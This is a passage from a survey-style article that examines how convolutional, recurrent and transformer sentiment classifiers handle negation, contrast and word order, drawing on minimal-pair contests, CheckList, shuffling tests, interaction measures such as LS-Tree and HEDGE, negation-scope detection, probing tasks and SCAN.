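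The results also depend on the attribution method. For the plain word2vec network, the share of sentences classified on the basis of B is twice as high with LIME as with integrated gradients. Gupta and colleagues call the score robust because the three methods rank the classifiers similarly, but this is weaker than agreement on the scores themselves. Some of the study's accuracies also look doubtful. When its word vectors were trained further, the CNN with ELMo reached 97.5 per cent on "but" sentences, compared with 86.5 per cent for a similar network tested by Krishna and colleagues. The training data may have included test sentences.

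In *A Mask-based Logic Rules Dissemination Method for Sentiment Classifiers* (2023), the same three researchers dropped the significance test and compared only the five highest-weighted words in each clause. They trained recurrent networks, not CNNs, to predict which clause to hide, and these networks scored higher than networks that used distillation or ELMo. However, when clause A is hidden, the explanation will very likely rest on B. The 109,919 tweets also suit the rule unusually well, because the researchers discarded tweets whose sentiment disagreed with the clause that the rule favours.

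*Learning from Noisy Crowd Labels with Logics* (2023) still builds the rule into the training of a sentiment classifier that has to learn from unreliable labels. Changing the text is a more direct test of whether a classifier follows a rule than assigning weights to words. *J-Miner* (2026) extracts short rules from sentiment classifiers built on large language models, uses the extracted rule to predict which way an edit should shift the classifier's output, and then makes the edit. One edit can change several of the rule's inputs, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of a single input. Swapping the clauses around "but" is a more controlled edit because every word stays in the sentence.

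## Controlled test sentences and the effect of one word on another

Swapping the clauses around "but" produces a minimal pair, two texts that differ in only one respect. If a classifier gives them different outputs, that difference must be the cause. Such tests use only a classifier's outputs, so researchers can compare a CNN, a recurrent network and a classifier that counts words on the same sentences.

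### Minimal pairs written to break sentiment systems

In 2017, a contest called Build It Break It, The Language Edition collected minimal pairs for sentiment. Teams of "builders" trained classifiers on SST. Teams of "breakers" then took new sentences from film reviews and changed each one slightly, trying to "break" the classifiers. A pair broke a system if the system classified one sentence correctly and the other wrongly. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) reports the results for six systems, three of them CNNs. The University of Melbourne trained two of the CNNs, one on labelled phrases and the other on whole sentences. The organisers added the third, Kalchbrenner and colleagues' DCNN.

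| System | Pairs that broke it (per cent) | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CNN trained on phrases | 24.4 | 0.518 |
| Linear classifier, n-grams of up to three words | 24.7 | 0.510 |
| DCNN | 25.1 | 0.483 |
| Networks on words and word pairs | 25.4 | 0.528 |
| Socher and colleagues' tree network | 26.0 | 0.457 |
| CNN trained on sentences | 28.6 | 0.490 |

The CNNs were broken about as often as classifiers that only record which short n-grams occur. The largest difference is between the two Melbourne CNNs, which suggests that phrase labels mattered more than architecture. All six percentages are consistent with a total of 574 test items, in which case those two networks differ by 24 broken pairs.

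The rates may be too low. Mahler, Cheung and colleagues (2017), who took part as breakers, report a rate of 72.6 per cent for their own pairs in *Breaking NLP*. The organisers scored each team by multiplying its breaking rate by the systems' accuracy on ordinary sentences, and this team scored 28.66. With an accuracy of about 80 per cent, that score implies a breaking rate of about 36 per cent, half the team's own figure. Perhaps the organisers divided the number of broken pairs by the number of sentences instead of pairs. That would halve every rate in the table but leave the order unchanged.

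The scoring also counts a system as unbroken if it gets both sentences wrong. One team changed "emotional power" to "emotional pain" in a sentence that remained favourable. All three CNNs classified both versions correctly, and both n-gram systems broke. The tree network classified both versions as negative, so it counted as unbroken too.

Another pair is relevant to the filter for "too" that Kalchbrenner and colleagues found in the DCNN. In the original sentence, a film is criticized as "a little too willing" to indulge its own weirdness. The breakers changed this to "just willing enough", which makes it mild praise. All six systems, including the DCNN, classified the original as negative and still did so after the edit, probably because the sentence also contains "bizarre" and "repulsive".

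A third pair reorders the words in a sentence about something that "doesn't get any more meaty and muscular". The breakers labelled the original as praise and the reordered version as criticism, but each CNN gave both versions the same label. Ettinger and colleagues caution that such a diffuse change makes it hard to tell what caused the failure. They also found some of the breakers' labels questionable.

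Ettinger and colleagues chose the printed pairs for interest and give no totals by phenomenon, so the contest provides no failure rate for negation or intensification. Many of the pairs tested other phenomena. In *Breaking Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews*, Staliūnaitė and Bonfil (2017) targeted modal verbs, subjective judgements and references that require knowledge of the world. In *BIBI System Description*, Li, Cohn and Baldwin (2017), who built the Melbourne CNNs, also trained a program to generate pairs by finding small changes that would mislead a classifier. Those pairs were less effective than the best handwritten ones against most systems, but about equally effective against the team's own sentence-trained CNN.

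### Convolutional and recurrent networks on the same sentences

*Comparative Study of CNN and RNN for Natural Language Processing* (Yin, Kann and colleagues, 2017) compared a one-layer CNN with an LSTM and a GRU, a recurrent network similar to the LSTM but with fewer gates. All three started from random word vectors and were tuned separately. On the two-class SST, the CNN reached 82.4 per cent, the LSTM 84.5 and the GRU 86.3.

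The CNN's lower accuracy fits the idea that it misses relations between distant words, but its 3.9-point gap from the GRU is hardly more than the 3.7-point gap between the best and worst of Krishna and colleagues' 100 runs of a single design. Yin and colleagues also found that accuracy varied widely with network size and the number of examples per training step, and their best CNN was very small, with 20 filters of width 3.

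Their examples are more informative. The CNN misclassified "It's a movie – and an album – you won't want to miss", while the GRU classified it correctly. SST splits "won't" into "wo" and "n't", which leaves two words between "n't" and "miss", so a filter of width 3 can't cover both. The CNN also misclassified "These are names to remember, in order to avoid them in the future" as positive. Here "remember" and "avoid" are five positions apart.

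The GRU made the opposite kind of mistake on "The result is mesmerizing – filled with menace and squalor", which it classified as negative. Yin and colleagues suggest that the unfavourable ending had too much influence, since their GRU classifies a sentence from its state after the last word. Max-pooling gives no extra weight to the end of the sentence.

The CNN and the GRU were about equally accurate on sentences of fewer than ten words, but the GRU's advantage grew with length after that. Yin and colleagues examined the errors and found that long SST sentences mostly consist of clauses with opposite sentiment, such as "this version is not classic like its predecessor ...". They conclude that the better architecture depends on how often a task requires understanding the whole sentence.

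This is plausible, but longer sentences also contain more words that compete for the same 20 pooled values, which would hurt the CNN even without contrasting clauses. Minimal pairs could distinguish the two explanations. One set would add neutral words to the end of a sentence, and the other would put the same words between "not" and the adjective. If the CNN fails because it can't connect distant words, only the second set should cause many new errors.

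### Shuffling the words

A more drastic test removes the order of the words altogether. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Baseline Needs More Love*, asked how much accuracy word order adds, and began with models that have no filters. One takes the average of a text's word vectors, and another takes the maximum of each entry. A third averages the vectors within each run of neighbouring words and then takes the maximum over all runs. A small network classifies the result. These are their accuracies on sentiment (SST and Yelp, both with two classes) and on sorting Yahoo questions by topic, next to the CNN results they took from earlier papers:

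| Model | SST | Yelp | Yahoo topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 83.9 | 93.6 | 73.1 |
| Maximum | 83.6 | 93.3 | 72.7 |
| Average within runs, then maximum | – | 95.8 | 73.5 |
| CNN | 88.1 | 95.1 | 70.9 |

The filters improve sentiment classification, more so on short sentences than on long reviews, but not topic classification. The model that takes the maximum of each entry is in effect a network with filters of width 1, because each entry of a learned word vector acts as one filter's score for that word. It reached 83.6 per cent on SST, almost ten points below the 93.2 per cent that Koupaee and Wang reported for a network of this kind. The gap is another reason to suspect that their training data overlapped with their test data.

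The third model matched the CNN on Yelp even though averaging ignores the order of the words within a run. It did so mainly by recording which words occur close together. So a CNN's advantage over a word count on sentiment may come largely from the closeness of words such as "not" and "great", and only slightly from their order.

For the shuffling test, Shen and colleagues trained an LSTM, not a CNN, with the words of every training text in random order, and tested it on intact texts. Shuffling lowered its accuracy on Yelp from 95.1 to 93.5 per cent and made no difference on Yahoo. One review that the LSTM got wrong only after training on shuffled texts praises the staff and then says "Food is just okay, not great." The loss of 1.6 points is small, but most reviews contain enough plainly favourable or unfavourable words to be classified without word order, so the average doesn't show how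 the network does on reviews like this one.

Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, ran a shuffling test that did include a CNN. For each test sentence, they found the phrase that counted most towards the prediction and moved its words to random places in the sentence, 100 times over. They then measured the average fall in the probability of the predicted class. In a separate test, they deleted the fifth of the words that counted most. These are the results on SST:

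| Network | Accuracy (per cent) | Fall after moving the words | Fall after deleting words |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, filter widths 3 to 5 | 85.0 | 0.016 | 0.494 |
| LSTM | 84.2 | 0.020 | 0.458 |
| BERT | 92.4 | 0.124 | 0.479 |

Deleting the important words lowered the CNN's probability by 49 percentage points on average, while scattering the words of the most important phrase lowered it by less than two points. The CNN's predictions depended far more on which words were present than on their positions. The LSTM was hardly more sensitive to word position on these sentences, although its design lets each word affect how it processes the next. On the much longer IMDb reviews, moving words caused falls of 0.012 for the CNN, 0.050 for the LSTM and 0.103 for BERT.

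The comparison is somewhat loose because the deleted words may differ from the scattered phrase. The most important phrase can also differ between networks, and if it is a single strong word, moving it should change little. The averages also cover all sentences, with or without a negator. Still, a CNN that relied heavily on word order within its strongest phrases should have shown a larger effect.

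### How researchers build tests for negation and intensifiers

Researchers can collect the sentences that classifiers get wrong and label them by phenomenon, instead of changing sentences. Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019), in *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification*, did this with BERT, a network built on ELMo, a bidirectional LSTM and a word-counting classifier. None of the four classifies with a CNN, but the method would work for one. They took the sentences that all four systems misclassified in the test sets of six collections. After removing wrongly labelled sentences, they had 836, of which 97 involved negation, 79 amplifiers such as "incredibly" and 13 reducers such as "kind of".

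To see what makes negation hard, Barnes and colleagues compared 100 negated sentences that the systems had classified correctly with 100 that they had misclassified. The average distance between the negator and the word expressing the judgement was almost the same, at 2.5 words in the correctly classified sentences and 2.7 in the misclassified ones. The main difference was that the word expressing the judgement lay outside the negator's scope, and so was not negated, in 80 per cent of the correctly classified sentences but only 25 per cent of the misclassified ones. Barnes and colleagues infer that classifiers learn to ignore most negations.

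This affects how to interpret any accuracy on "negated sentences", including the 81.4 per cent that Krishna and colleagues' figures imply for a plain CNN. If many of those sentences resemble "the film is good, not long", a classifier can get them right while ignoring "not". A good test set has to include only sentences in which the negator applies to the judgement, or score the other sentences separately.

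Barnes and colleagues also used their collection to test whether phrase labels help. BERT trained on SST sentences alone got 23.9 per cent of the negation cases right, and BERT trained on phrases got 38.6 per cent. For amplifiers the figures were 13.9 and 31.9 per cent. The researchers say this confirms that phrase labels teach composition, but the comparison favours the phrase-trained network. Of the 836 sentences, 361 come from SST, and these were included only because the sentence-trained BERT had misclassified them. It therefore scores zero on them, while a different network that was no better overall would still get some right. On the whole SST test set, phrase labels raised five-class accuracy only from 53.0 to 55.1 per cent.

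CheckList, a method and software tool for writing tests, avoids this selection effect because its users write the sentences themselves. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, took the idea of testing one function at a time from software engineering. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes CheckList's three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple sentences with known labels. An invariance test changes a sentence in a way that should not affect the prediction. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the prediction in a known direction.

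All three types of test suit this question. A minimum functionality test for negation could include "The film is not bad". An invariance test could add "not long" to "the film is good", which should leave the judgement favourable. A directional test for intensifiers would add "very" and check that the score rises for "good" and falls for "bad". The tool fills templates with many different words, so a result need not depend on one adjective.

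Ribeiro and colleagues found serious failures in commercial and research systems. In a talk on *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro said these were commercial systems from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, along with BERT and its variant RoBERTa. In one user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many faults as people without it. Zhou and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues also used minimal pairs in their 2026 experiments on negation in transformers, comparing prompts with and without "not" before intervening inside the models.

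### Measuring whether two words interact

A minimal pair with "not" compares two outputs. With two more, researchers can calculate whether the joint effect of two words differs from the sum of their separate effects. Write $F$ for the network's score, $a$ and $b$ for the two words, and $\varnothing$ for the text without either of them:

$$I(a,b) = F(ab) - F(a) - F(b) + F(\varnothing)$$

Researchers usually put a neutral placeholder where a word is missing. If each word adds a fixed amount to the score, the terms cancel and $I$ is zero, so a non-zero $I$ means the model does more than add up fixed word scores.

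In the three-filter network, which reverses "good" and "bad" with filters of width 1, "not" alone scores 4 and an empty text scores 0. The interaction is $4-4-6+0=-6$ for "not good" and $5-4-3+0=-2$ for "not bad". Both are negative, although adding "not" lowers the score of "good" and raises that of "bad". The effect $E$ from the proposed ablation experiment tests reversal more directly, and in this network it is −2 for "good" and +2 for "bad".

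The interaction misses the reversal because it subtracts the effect "not" has alone from the effect it has when added to another word. Here "not" alone adds 4, so an effect of +2 gives an interaction of −2. Two other invented networks show how much the interaction depends on that baseline. One has filters of width 2 for "not good" and "not bad". It gives "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad" the same scores as the three-filter network (6, 3, 4 and 5), but gives 0 to "not" alone. The other is the network from the beginning, which treats "not" as unfavourable everywhere.

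| Measure | Three filters of width 1 | Filters for "not good" and "not bad" | "Not" always unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction, "not good" | −6 | −2 | 0 |
| Interaction, "not bad" | −2 | +2 | +1 |
| Effect of "not" on "good" | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Effect of "not" on "bad" | +2 | +2 | −1 |

The last column shows why interaction should not be treated as evidence of success. The network in that column classifies "not good" correctly with no interaction, and it misclassifies "not bad" despite a positive interaction. Only the effects in the bottom two rows show its fault.

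The first two columns show the limit of testing only outputs. Both networks pass the reversal test with identical numbers, but one records that "not" and an adjective occur somewhere in the same sentence, while the other detects two particular word pairs. The test shows that the prediction changes in the right direction, but not how the network produces the change. More test sentences can narrow down the possibilities. For example, the three-filter network must give "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" the same score, whereas the other network can score them differently. But several sets of filters can always produce the same outputs on a finite list of sentences, so identifying the filters responsible requires looking inside the network or switching parts of it off.

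Max-pooling also creates interactions between words that have no grammatical relation, because it keeps only each filter's highest score. If one filter scores "superb" at 5 and "moving" at 4, a sentence with both words has a pooled value of 5, and the interaction is $5-5-4+0=-4$. Some interaction is therefore expected in a CNN, so it is useful to compare interactions between different pairs of words, or between the same words in different arrangements.

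### LS-Tree

*LS-Tree* (Chen and Jordan, 2019) measured interactions in a word-counting model, a bidirectional LSTM, BERT and a CNN of Kim's type with an added hidden layer. The method runs the model on each phrase in the sentence's parse tree, with placeholders for the other words. It then finds the word weights whose sums best match the model's scores for all the phrases. A phrase's interaction score is how much the weights change when the fit includes that phrase as well as its parts.

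For a two-word phrase, this reduces to the measure above. In the three-filter network, the single-word weights are 4 for "not" and 6 for "good". They add up to 10, but the phrase scores only 4, an interaction of −6. The least-squares fit lowers each weight by 2, a third of the size of the interaction. For "not bad", it lowers each weight by only 2/3. LS-Tree would therefore find three times as much interaction in "not good" as in "not bad", even though the network shifts both adjectives equally far.

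Chen and Jordan applied the method to words that express negation or contrast. They divided each score by the network's average score over all words and phrases. For each word on SST, the table gives the phrase in which the word joins its neighbours in the tree, followed by the word alone:

| Network | "not" in its phrase | "not" alone | "but" in its phrase | "but" alone | "although" in its phrase | "although" alone |
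|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 1.67 | 4.59 | 1.69 | 1.44 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| LSTM | 1.75 | 2.58 | 1.50 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| BERT | 1.71 | 4.38 | 2.15 | 1.76 | 1.74 | 3.26 |

In the CNN, phrases with "not" or "but" had about 1.7 times the average score, so the CNN was not simply adding up the words around them. On this measure it matched the LSTM and BERT on "not". Its score for "although" was slightly below average, while BERT's was well above. The test set has only 872 sentences, so the figures for rarer words probably rest on few examples.

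Networks with equal ratios can still have unequal effects, because their average scores differ. Multiplying the ratios by those averages (0.634, 0.79 and 1.238) gives interaction scores for "not" of about 1.1 in the CNN, 1.4 in the LSTM and 2.1 in BERT. Chen and Jordan also say that the CNN and the LSTM catch up with BERT on Yelp, where there is far more training data. The CNN's ratio for "not" is higher than BERT's there, 2.29 against 1.38, but after multiplication its score is about 0.37 and BERT's is 1.03. Which comparison is fairer is debatable, since a more confident network has larger scores of every kind.

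All the networks also responded strongly to the word "not" alone, and in the CNN this response was 4.6 times the average. Chen and Jordan regard a strong response as a sign that a network wrongly gives the word a sentiment of its own, perhaps because "not" is more common in negative reviews. That agrees with Jacovi and colleagues' filters, in which "not" contributed the same amount before every adjective. A strong response does not prove an error, though, because the three-filter network gives "not" alone a score of 4 and still handles both adjectives correctly.

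The interaction scores in the table have no sign, so they would be equally high for a network that turns "not bad" into praise and one that turns it into strong criticism. Chen and Jordan could have distinguished these two networks only by reporting the effect of "not" separately for favourable and unfavourable words. Their word list also contains no intensifiers.

One small comparison, of "while" in three Yelp reviews, is closer to a controlled test. The CNN's score for the phrase around "while" was 1.14 times the average when the word expressed contrast, 0.78 times when it referred to time and 0.21 times when it was a noun, as in "for a while". BERT separated contrast from the other two uses more sharply, with values of 2.17, 0.06 and 0.08. The rest of the sentence also differs between the reviews, so the meaning of "while" is only one possible reason for the different scores.

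The choice of scale can also make words appear to interact when they don't. LS-Tree uses the logarithm of a class probability, and Chen and colleagues' hierarchical explanations use the probability itself. Neither is additive, even when the underlying score $z$ is. Suppose a classifier only counts words, "dull" and "slow" each lower $z$ by 3, and an empty text has $z=0$. The probability of "negative" is 0.953 for either word alone, 0.998 for both and 0.5 for neither, which gives an interaction of −0.41. On the logarithmic scale it is −0.60. On $z$ it is zero, as it should be, so $z$ is the better scale for testing whether a CNN combines words.

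### Hierarchical explanations

Chen and colleagues used interactions to show how a network builds up its prediction for a sentence. Their method, HEDGE, tries every way to cut the sentence in two and chooses the cut where the parts interact least. It then repeats this on the pieces until only single words remain. HEDGE measures the interaction between two pieces by averaging $I$ over versions of the sentence in which the neighbouring pieces are present or missing. Words that the network treats as a unit should stay together longest.

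The clearest example concerns negation, but it compares BERT with the LSTM, and Chen and colleagues print no such analysis for the CNN. BERT correctly classified a favourable review containing "not a bad", and HEDGE separated that phrase from the rest of the review in its first step. The LSTM classified the same review as negative, and HEDGE did not isolate the phrase, showing only "bad" as unfavourable. Another pair of examples shows the same difference for "never fails".

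The human evaluation of HEDGE did include the CNN. Nine crowd workers saw 100 IMDb reviews, each with the phrase of up to five words that HEDGE ranked highest, and guessed the network's prediction. They were right for 84 per cent of the CNN's predictions, 89 per cent of the LSTM's and 75 per cent of BERT's. A short phrase was thus often enough to guess what the CNN would predict, which is expected if the network decides from n-grams. But the LSTM's figure was higher, so success at guessing doesn't show which architecture made the predictions, and the workers could also use the review itself.

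HEDGE keeps only neighbouring words together, so it cannot show "not" and a distant "good" as a unit. *PE* (2024), a paper on a faster method, lists this among the limits of earlier work. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022) drops the restriction, but the number of calculations then grows with the square of the sentence length.

Measuring interactions between separated words would be especially useful for a CNN, because its filter widths predict how the interactions should change with distance. If a network relies on filters that join "not" to "good", their interaction should change once the words are too far apart for its widest filter to cover both. Any interaction that remains must arise after the filters, from max-pooling or a later layer. In the invented networks, adding neutral words between "not" and "good" would leave the interaction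 at −6 in the three-filter network, but the first added word would change it from −2 to 0 in the network with width-2 filters.

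## Convolutional networks trained or tested on sentence structure itself

A sentiment classifier may be unable to connect "not" with a distant "good" because its training didn't require it to. Its labels don't mark which words a negator affects, and training rewards correct predictions however the classifier reaches them. Between 2016 and 2019, several researchers trained convolutional networks directly on sentence structure or tested them on it. Their results give a better idea of what convolution can learn when the task requires it.

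### Marking the scope of a negator

Qian, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Speculation and Negation Scope Detection via Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a CNN to decide, for each word in a sentence, whether it lies in the scope of a given negator. Their data came from BioScope, a collection of biomedical abstracts, papers and clinical records in which annotators had marked negators and their scopes. In one of the paper's examples, "He does not like playing football but likes swimming", the scope is "not like playing football". (BioScope counts the negator as part of its scope.)

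The filters don't slide over the sentence. A parser first draws a tree for it, and the filters slide along the path through the tree from the negator to the word in question. In a dependency tree, each word hangs from the word it modifies or completes. The path from "not" to "playing" then consists of words, grammatical relations and arrows for going up or down:

not ↑ neg ↑ does ↓ prep ↓ like ↓ pcomp ↓ playing

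Each of 200 filters covers three neighbouring items on this path. The network keeps each filter's highest score, lowest score and a weighted average, and passes them through a hidden layer. Its only other input is the word's distance from the negator.

Such a path can bring distant words together. In "the film is not good" and "the film is not, despite its fine cast and lavish sets, good", a dependency parser would normally attach "not" directly to "good", so the path between them is the same in both sentences. A filter sliding over the words of the second sentence would need a width of 11, counting commas, to cover both. The parser therefore already makes the long-distance connection that a one-layer CNN fails to make. It can also introduce errors. In the path above, it treated the verb "like" as a preposition.

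Qian and colleagues trained their network on the abstracts and tested it on all three kinds of text. The table gives the percentage of negation scopes in which their network and three earlier systems classified every word correctly. A constituency tree, the alternative to a dependency tree, groups words into nested phrases.

| System | Abstracts | Clinical records | Full papers |
|---|---|---|---|
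| CNN on dependency paths | 77.1 | 87.8 | 54.0 |
| CNN on constituency paths | 70.9 | 89.7 | 55.3 |
| Comparison of parse trees (2013) | 76.9 | 85.3 | 61.2 |
| Hand-written rules with a trained ranking (2012) | 74.4 | 90.7 | 70.2 |
| Classification of whole phrases (2010) | 81.8 | 89.8 | 64.0 |

On the abstracts, a baseline classifier that also had information from the parse trees got only 46.4 per cent of scopes right, so the CNN made much better use of the trees. But the CNN beat the 2013 system by only 0.2 points, or about four of 1,719 scopes, and the 2010 system did better than both.

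Most of the gain over the baseline came from finding where a scope ends. The beginning is easier to find because BioScope's scopes usually start at or near the negator. "Unable" is an exception because its scope includes the subject before it, and the CNN got only 16.7 per cent of scopes right for that word.

The drop on full papers is harder to explain. Qian and colleagues attribute it partly to longer and more complicated sentences, but negated sentences in the full papers are only slightly longer than those in the abstracts, averaging 30.6 words against 29.3. The parser may have contributed, because its training data may have included some of the test sentences from the abstracts. They trained it on hand-corrected trees for GENIA, the corpus from which BioScope took its abstracts. Any such overlap would have helped the parser on abstracts but not on full papers.

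The network did learn which paths tend to lead from a negator to the words in its scope. The experiment doesn't test whether convolution can find scope in plain text, because no version of the network applied its filters to the words in their original order. No version used distance alone either, though that could have done fairly well on the clinical records, where the average scope is 3.9 words long. A sentiment classifier of Kim's type has neither the parse trees nor the marked scopes, so these scores are not evidence that it would learn scope.

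### Finding word order and clause order in a sentence vector

Max-pooling leaves a sentence classifier with a single vector, or list of numbers, for each sentence. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, tested what such vectors contain. They trained encoders, networks that turn a sentence into a fixed-length vector, on tasks such as translation. They then froze the encoders' weights and trained probes to predict ten properties of a sentence from its vector.

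The convolutional encoder has eight layers of width-3 filters, so its top layer can combine information from 17 consecutive words. Learned gates control how much of each filter's output passes to the next layer. The encoder then applies max-pooling over the sentence. Unlike Kim's network, it has position vectors that mark each word's place in the sentence.

Two of the ten probing tasks concern order. In the first, the probe has to detect whether someone has swapped two neighbouring words, as in "What you are doing out there?" In the second, every sentence has two coordinate clauses, and in half of the sentences the researchers exchanged them. One original sentence is "They might be only memories, but I can still feel each one". The altered version starts with the feeling and puts the memories after "but". Each task has 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences, all from books,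 and guessing gives 50 per cent. The LSTMs in this table read in both directions and use max-pooling:

| Source of the judgement | Swapped words | Exchanged clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 50.8 | 54.8 |
| CNN, untrained | 62.0 | 59.6 |
| CNN, trained to translate into German | 72.3 | 75.1 |
| CNN, trained to produce parse trees | 83.6 | 73.8 |
| LSTM, untrained | 70.6 | 68.3 |
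| LSTM, trained to translate into German | 72.1 | 76.2 |
| LSTM, trained to produce parse trees | 82.1 | 71.9 |
| People | 98.0 | 85.0 |

After the same training, the convolutional and recurrent encoders scored about the same. People did better than both but reached only 85 per cent on exchanged clauses, because some sentences sound natural with their clauses in either order.

The untrained encoders are the control. Their weights are random, so anything a probe finds in their vectors comes from the word vectors, the encoder's design and the probe's own training. On exchanged clauses, the CNN trained on translation scores 75.1, which is 25 points above guessing, but the untrained CNN is already almost 10 points above guessing. The trained LSTM has a similar score, 76.2, but training added only 7.9 points to it, compared with 15.5 for the CNN. The recurrent design retains more information about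 order before training, and the convolutional one depends more on training.

Passing this control shows that training put information about word order into the vector, but not that a classifier would use it. Conneau and colleagues also trained sentiment classifiers on the same fixed vectors, and the results on the two-class SST were almost the opposite of those on word order. The parse-tree CNN had the highest score on swapped words of all the encoders tested, but a sentiment classifier using its vectors reached only 63.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 65.8 for the untrained CNN. The plain average of word vectors, which can't detect swapped words, reached 82.3 per cent and beat every version of the convolutional encoder.

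The parse-tree encoder had kept information about word order but lost most of the information about which words a sentence contained. In another task, a probe had to identify which of 1,000 words was in a sentence. It succeeded for 8.7 per cent of this encoder's vectors and 91.6 per cent of the averages. Sentiment depends heavily on particular words, so the classifier had plenty of information about sentence structure but little about the words in it.

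Detecting exchanged clauses also doesn't require a network to have learned what "but" does. In the altered sentence about memories, "each one" comes before the memories it refers to, which sounds odd whatever the conjunction. A probe could rely on such clues without any information about which clause matters more. The encoder's position vectors also help, because they let it record whether "they" came early or late.

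### Combining familiar instructions in new ways

Instructions can also be used to test what a network has learned about sentence structure. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of artificial commands such as "jump twice and walk", each paired with the sequence of actions it calls for. A person who learns a new verb, "dax", immediately understands "dax twice". The recurrent networks that Lake and Baroni tested could handle new commands that resembled their training examples, but failed at this kind of generalization.

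Dessì and Baroni (2019), in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, gave the same problem to a convolutional network designed for translation. One stack of filters processes the command and another produces the actions, and an attention mechanism lets the second stack draw on any word of the command at each step. They divided the commands into training and test sets in three ways:

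- The random split puts 80 per cent of the commands in training and the rest in the test, so test commands are new but of a familiar kind.
- In the "jump" split, training includes "jump" only as a command by itself, along with other verbs in all combinations. The test consists of every longer command with "jump".
- In the "around right" split, training includes "around left" and "opposite right", but never "around right", which appears in every test command.

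Each score is the percentage of test commands for which the network produced the correct sequence. The CNN scores are averages over five runs, and the recurrent results come from earlier papers.

| Network | Random | "jump" | "around right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 99.8 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| GRU | 100.0 | 12.5 | – |
| CNN | 100.0 | 69.2 | 56.7 |

The comparison somewhat favours the CNN. Dessì and Baroni tried about 2,500 combinations of settings and reported the best one for each split. They had no suitable validation commands, so they chose the settings using the test results. A single configuration that did well on all three splits scored 60.7 per cent on "jump" and 53.3 on "around right". The CNN also had four times as many parameters as the best LSTM. But these advantages don't come close to explaining a gap of more than 50 points.

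Runs that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of 8.2 points on "jump" and 10.2 on "around right". If the results follow a normal distribution, two runs would differ on average by about 9 and 12 points respectively, far more than the gap between Krishna and colleagues' best and worst sentiment networks. All the SCAN runs got the random split right, so networks that perform equally well on familiar commands can generalize very differently.

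Dessì and Baroni found that the CNN's errors were spread fairly evenly across words. They had first suspected that it had learned some rules and missed others, for instance "twice" but not "thrice", which would have clustered the errors around certain words. The network carried out "jump left after walk" correctly but left out the jump in "jump left after run". It also completed "run around right" but stopped too early on "walk around right". In SCAN, "walk" and "run" occur in exactly the same contexts, so a network that applied a rule would treat them alike. Dessì and Baroni concluded that the CNN generalized to a considerable degree without anything like rules. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) describes a similar result with networks that developed codes for describing objects to each other. Some of the less compositional codes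 worked just as well for new objects.

Filter width affected the results differently on the two splits. On the "jump" split, the widest filters did best and the narrowest worst. On "around right", the network did best with wide filters for the command and filters of width 1 for the actions, and with those settings it scored higher than its best on "jump". Dessì and Baroni had no explanation for this. The number of words the network can span is unlikely to be the reason, since the longest commands have only nine.

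The advantage over LSTMs also appears outside SCAN. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) put the same convolutional design through a broader set of artificial tests. According to *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (2024), a transformer did best on average, and the convolutional network did better than the LSTM.

### From instructions to clauses in a review

Some SCAN commands require something fairly close to clause composition. "Turn left after jump" means jumping first, so "after" determines how the two parts combine, much as "but" determines which part of a review counts more. The perfect score on the random split means that a deep convolutional network can learn such a relation for familiar verbs.

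But the SCAN network can attend to individual words of the command, whereas a one-layer sentiment classifier has only its pooled vector. When Dessì and Baroni let the network use attention from only some of its layers, accuracy on the two harder splits usually fell sharply. In informal experiments, shallow CNNs couldn't learn even the random split.

The training signal also differs. A SCAN answer lists every action, so a network that misinterprets "after" makes a visible mistake. A review has a single label, which gives no such signal about "but" when adding up the favourable and unfavourable words already produces the right answer.

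The same way of dividing the data would work well here. An experimenter could remove every training sentence in which "not" applies to "dull", keep other sentences with either word, and then test "not dull". Comparing the effect of "not" on "dull" with its effect on adjectives that the network has seen negated would show whether it had learned more than a list of phrases. One confound is that "dull" and "boring" have similar word vectors before training starts, so a filter that has learned "not boring" may respond to "not dull" without having learned a general rule. In light of the SCAN results, where success with one word did not guarantee success with its nearest equivalent, the test should also include many adjectives and several seeds.

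### Short convolutions in language models

Small filters have recently returned as a component of language models. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, called them Canon layers and showed that they can be added to many kinds of network. A Canon layer replaces each value $h_t$ at position $t$ by a weighted sum that includes the three positions before it:

$$h'_t = w_0 h_t + w_1 h_{t-1} + w_2 h_{t-2} + w_3 h_{t-3}$$

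This is a filter of width 4 that handles each entry of the vector separately, as the first-layer filters of the 2014 DCNN did. There is no max-pooling, so the result at every position goes on to later layers.

Allen-Zhu (2026), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 8 billion parameters, with and without Canon layers. At the largest size, the models with the layers needed about 30 per cent less training text to reach the same score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and problem solving. The layers add less than 0.2 per cent to the parameter count. The comparison also changed how the models mark word positions, so the saving can't be attributed to the Canon layers alone.

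These filters probably do a different job from Kim's. Allen-Zhu reports that in the earlier experiments, even Canon layers with fixed random weights brought large gains. A random filter has not learned to recognise "not good" or any other phrase, but it makes information about the preceding words available at the current position, where later layers can combine it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, found evidence of something similar in Mamba, a recurrent language model with built-in short convolutions. Mamba's convolution in layer 39 appeared to shift information about a name to the next position.

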